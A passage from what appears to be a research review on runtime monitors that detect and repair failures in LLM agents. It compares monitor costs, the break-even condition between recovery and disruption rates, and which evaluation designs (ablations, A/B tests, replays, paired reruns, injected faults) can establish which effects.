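Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 20% of the failures as a judge, but its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent running all 425 tasks to completion. StopLoss's checks cost $0.44.

### Dubey's repairs and the break-even condition

The break-even condition explains why Dubey's best repair helped while most of the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested did harm. Dubey's failure rate (p) was about 0.48, the repair's recovery rate (r) was 0.44 (25 of the 57 failed runs), and its disruption rate (d) was zero, which together give the gain of about 21 percentage points. In Vasudev and colleagues' test of Qwen on HotPotQA, the critic's disruption rate was slightly higher than its recovery rate.

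Timing probably contributed to this difference. Dubey's checks on totals and coverage run after the agent has answered, so they don't disturb a healthy run unless one fails. The critic could interrupt an agent that was about to give the right answer.

The advantage is less certain for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose the checks' true false-alarm rate is 4.6% and repair breaks half of the runs they wrongly flag. Then d is 0.023, and with r at 0.44 the threshold is about 5%, so an agent that fails 5% of its tasks would gain almost nothing.

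### What each evaluation design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | whether a group of features matters | which feature is responsible |
| A/B test | the average effect in real use | effects on outcomes that nobody recorded |
| Shadow mode | whether guidance changes how often faults appear | whether more tasks succeed |
| Replay of finished runs | false alarms, missed failures and savings from stopping | how an agent would respond to a message |
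| Paired reruns | recovery and disruption | how much of the change is luck |
| Retry control | how much a new attempt achieves by itself | which part of the repair helps |
| Injected faults | detection delay | how well the monitor detects natural failures |

The ablation of EmbodiedAct has the weakness in the first row, because Zhang and colleagues removed the monitor and the fast repairs together.

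An A/B test on live traffic can detect much smaller effects than a typical benchmark can. Nanda and colleagues found a significant fall of 0.22 percentage points in the share of tool calls that failed. Vasudev and colleagues ran 202 household tasks three times each, and estimate that they could reliably detect only changes of about four points or more in task success. Nanda and colleagues caution that other experiments at Meta may have affected how often they observed faults. Random assignment should spread such effects across both groups, so this is a bigger problem for their estimate that 29% of runs have a fault than for the A/B test.

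Replaying recorded runs works well for testing a monitor that only stops them. The agent behaves as it did in the recording until the alarm, and the rest of the recording shows whether it would have succeeded if left running. This let Liang and colleagues compare StopLoss with several LLM judges on the same runs. But if a monitor sends the agent a message, the recording can't show how the agent would have responded.

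Paired reruns can measure the effect of a message, but they need a retry control to account for luck. Researchers could apply both to long simulations by saving the program's state at each alarm and continuing from it three times, once without interruption, once with a plain retry and once with the repair. They would need to include false alarms as well as correct ones to measure disruption. Vasudev and colleagues also used a control that separates the effect of the message from that of the interruption. When they rolled back actions without telling the agent why, success on HotPotQA was one point lower for Qwen and two points lower for GLM than when they included a message. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

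Detection rates for injected faults are hard to compare between agents because they depend on how much of the run is left after the fault. Dubey's alarm caught 38% of injected faults in runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% in similar runs by Qwen2.5. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the fault, compared with eight for Qwen. Among runs with a similar number of steps left, the rates were 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.
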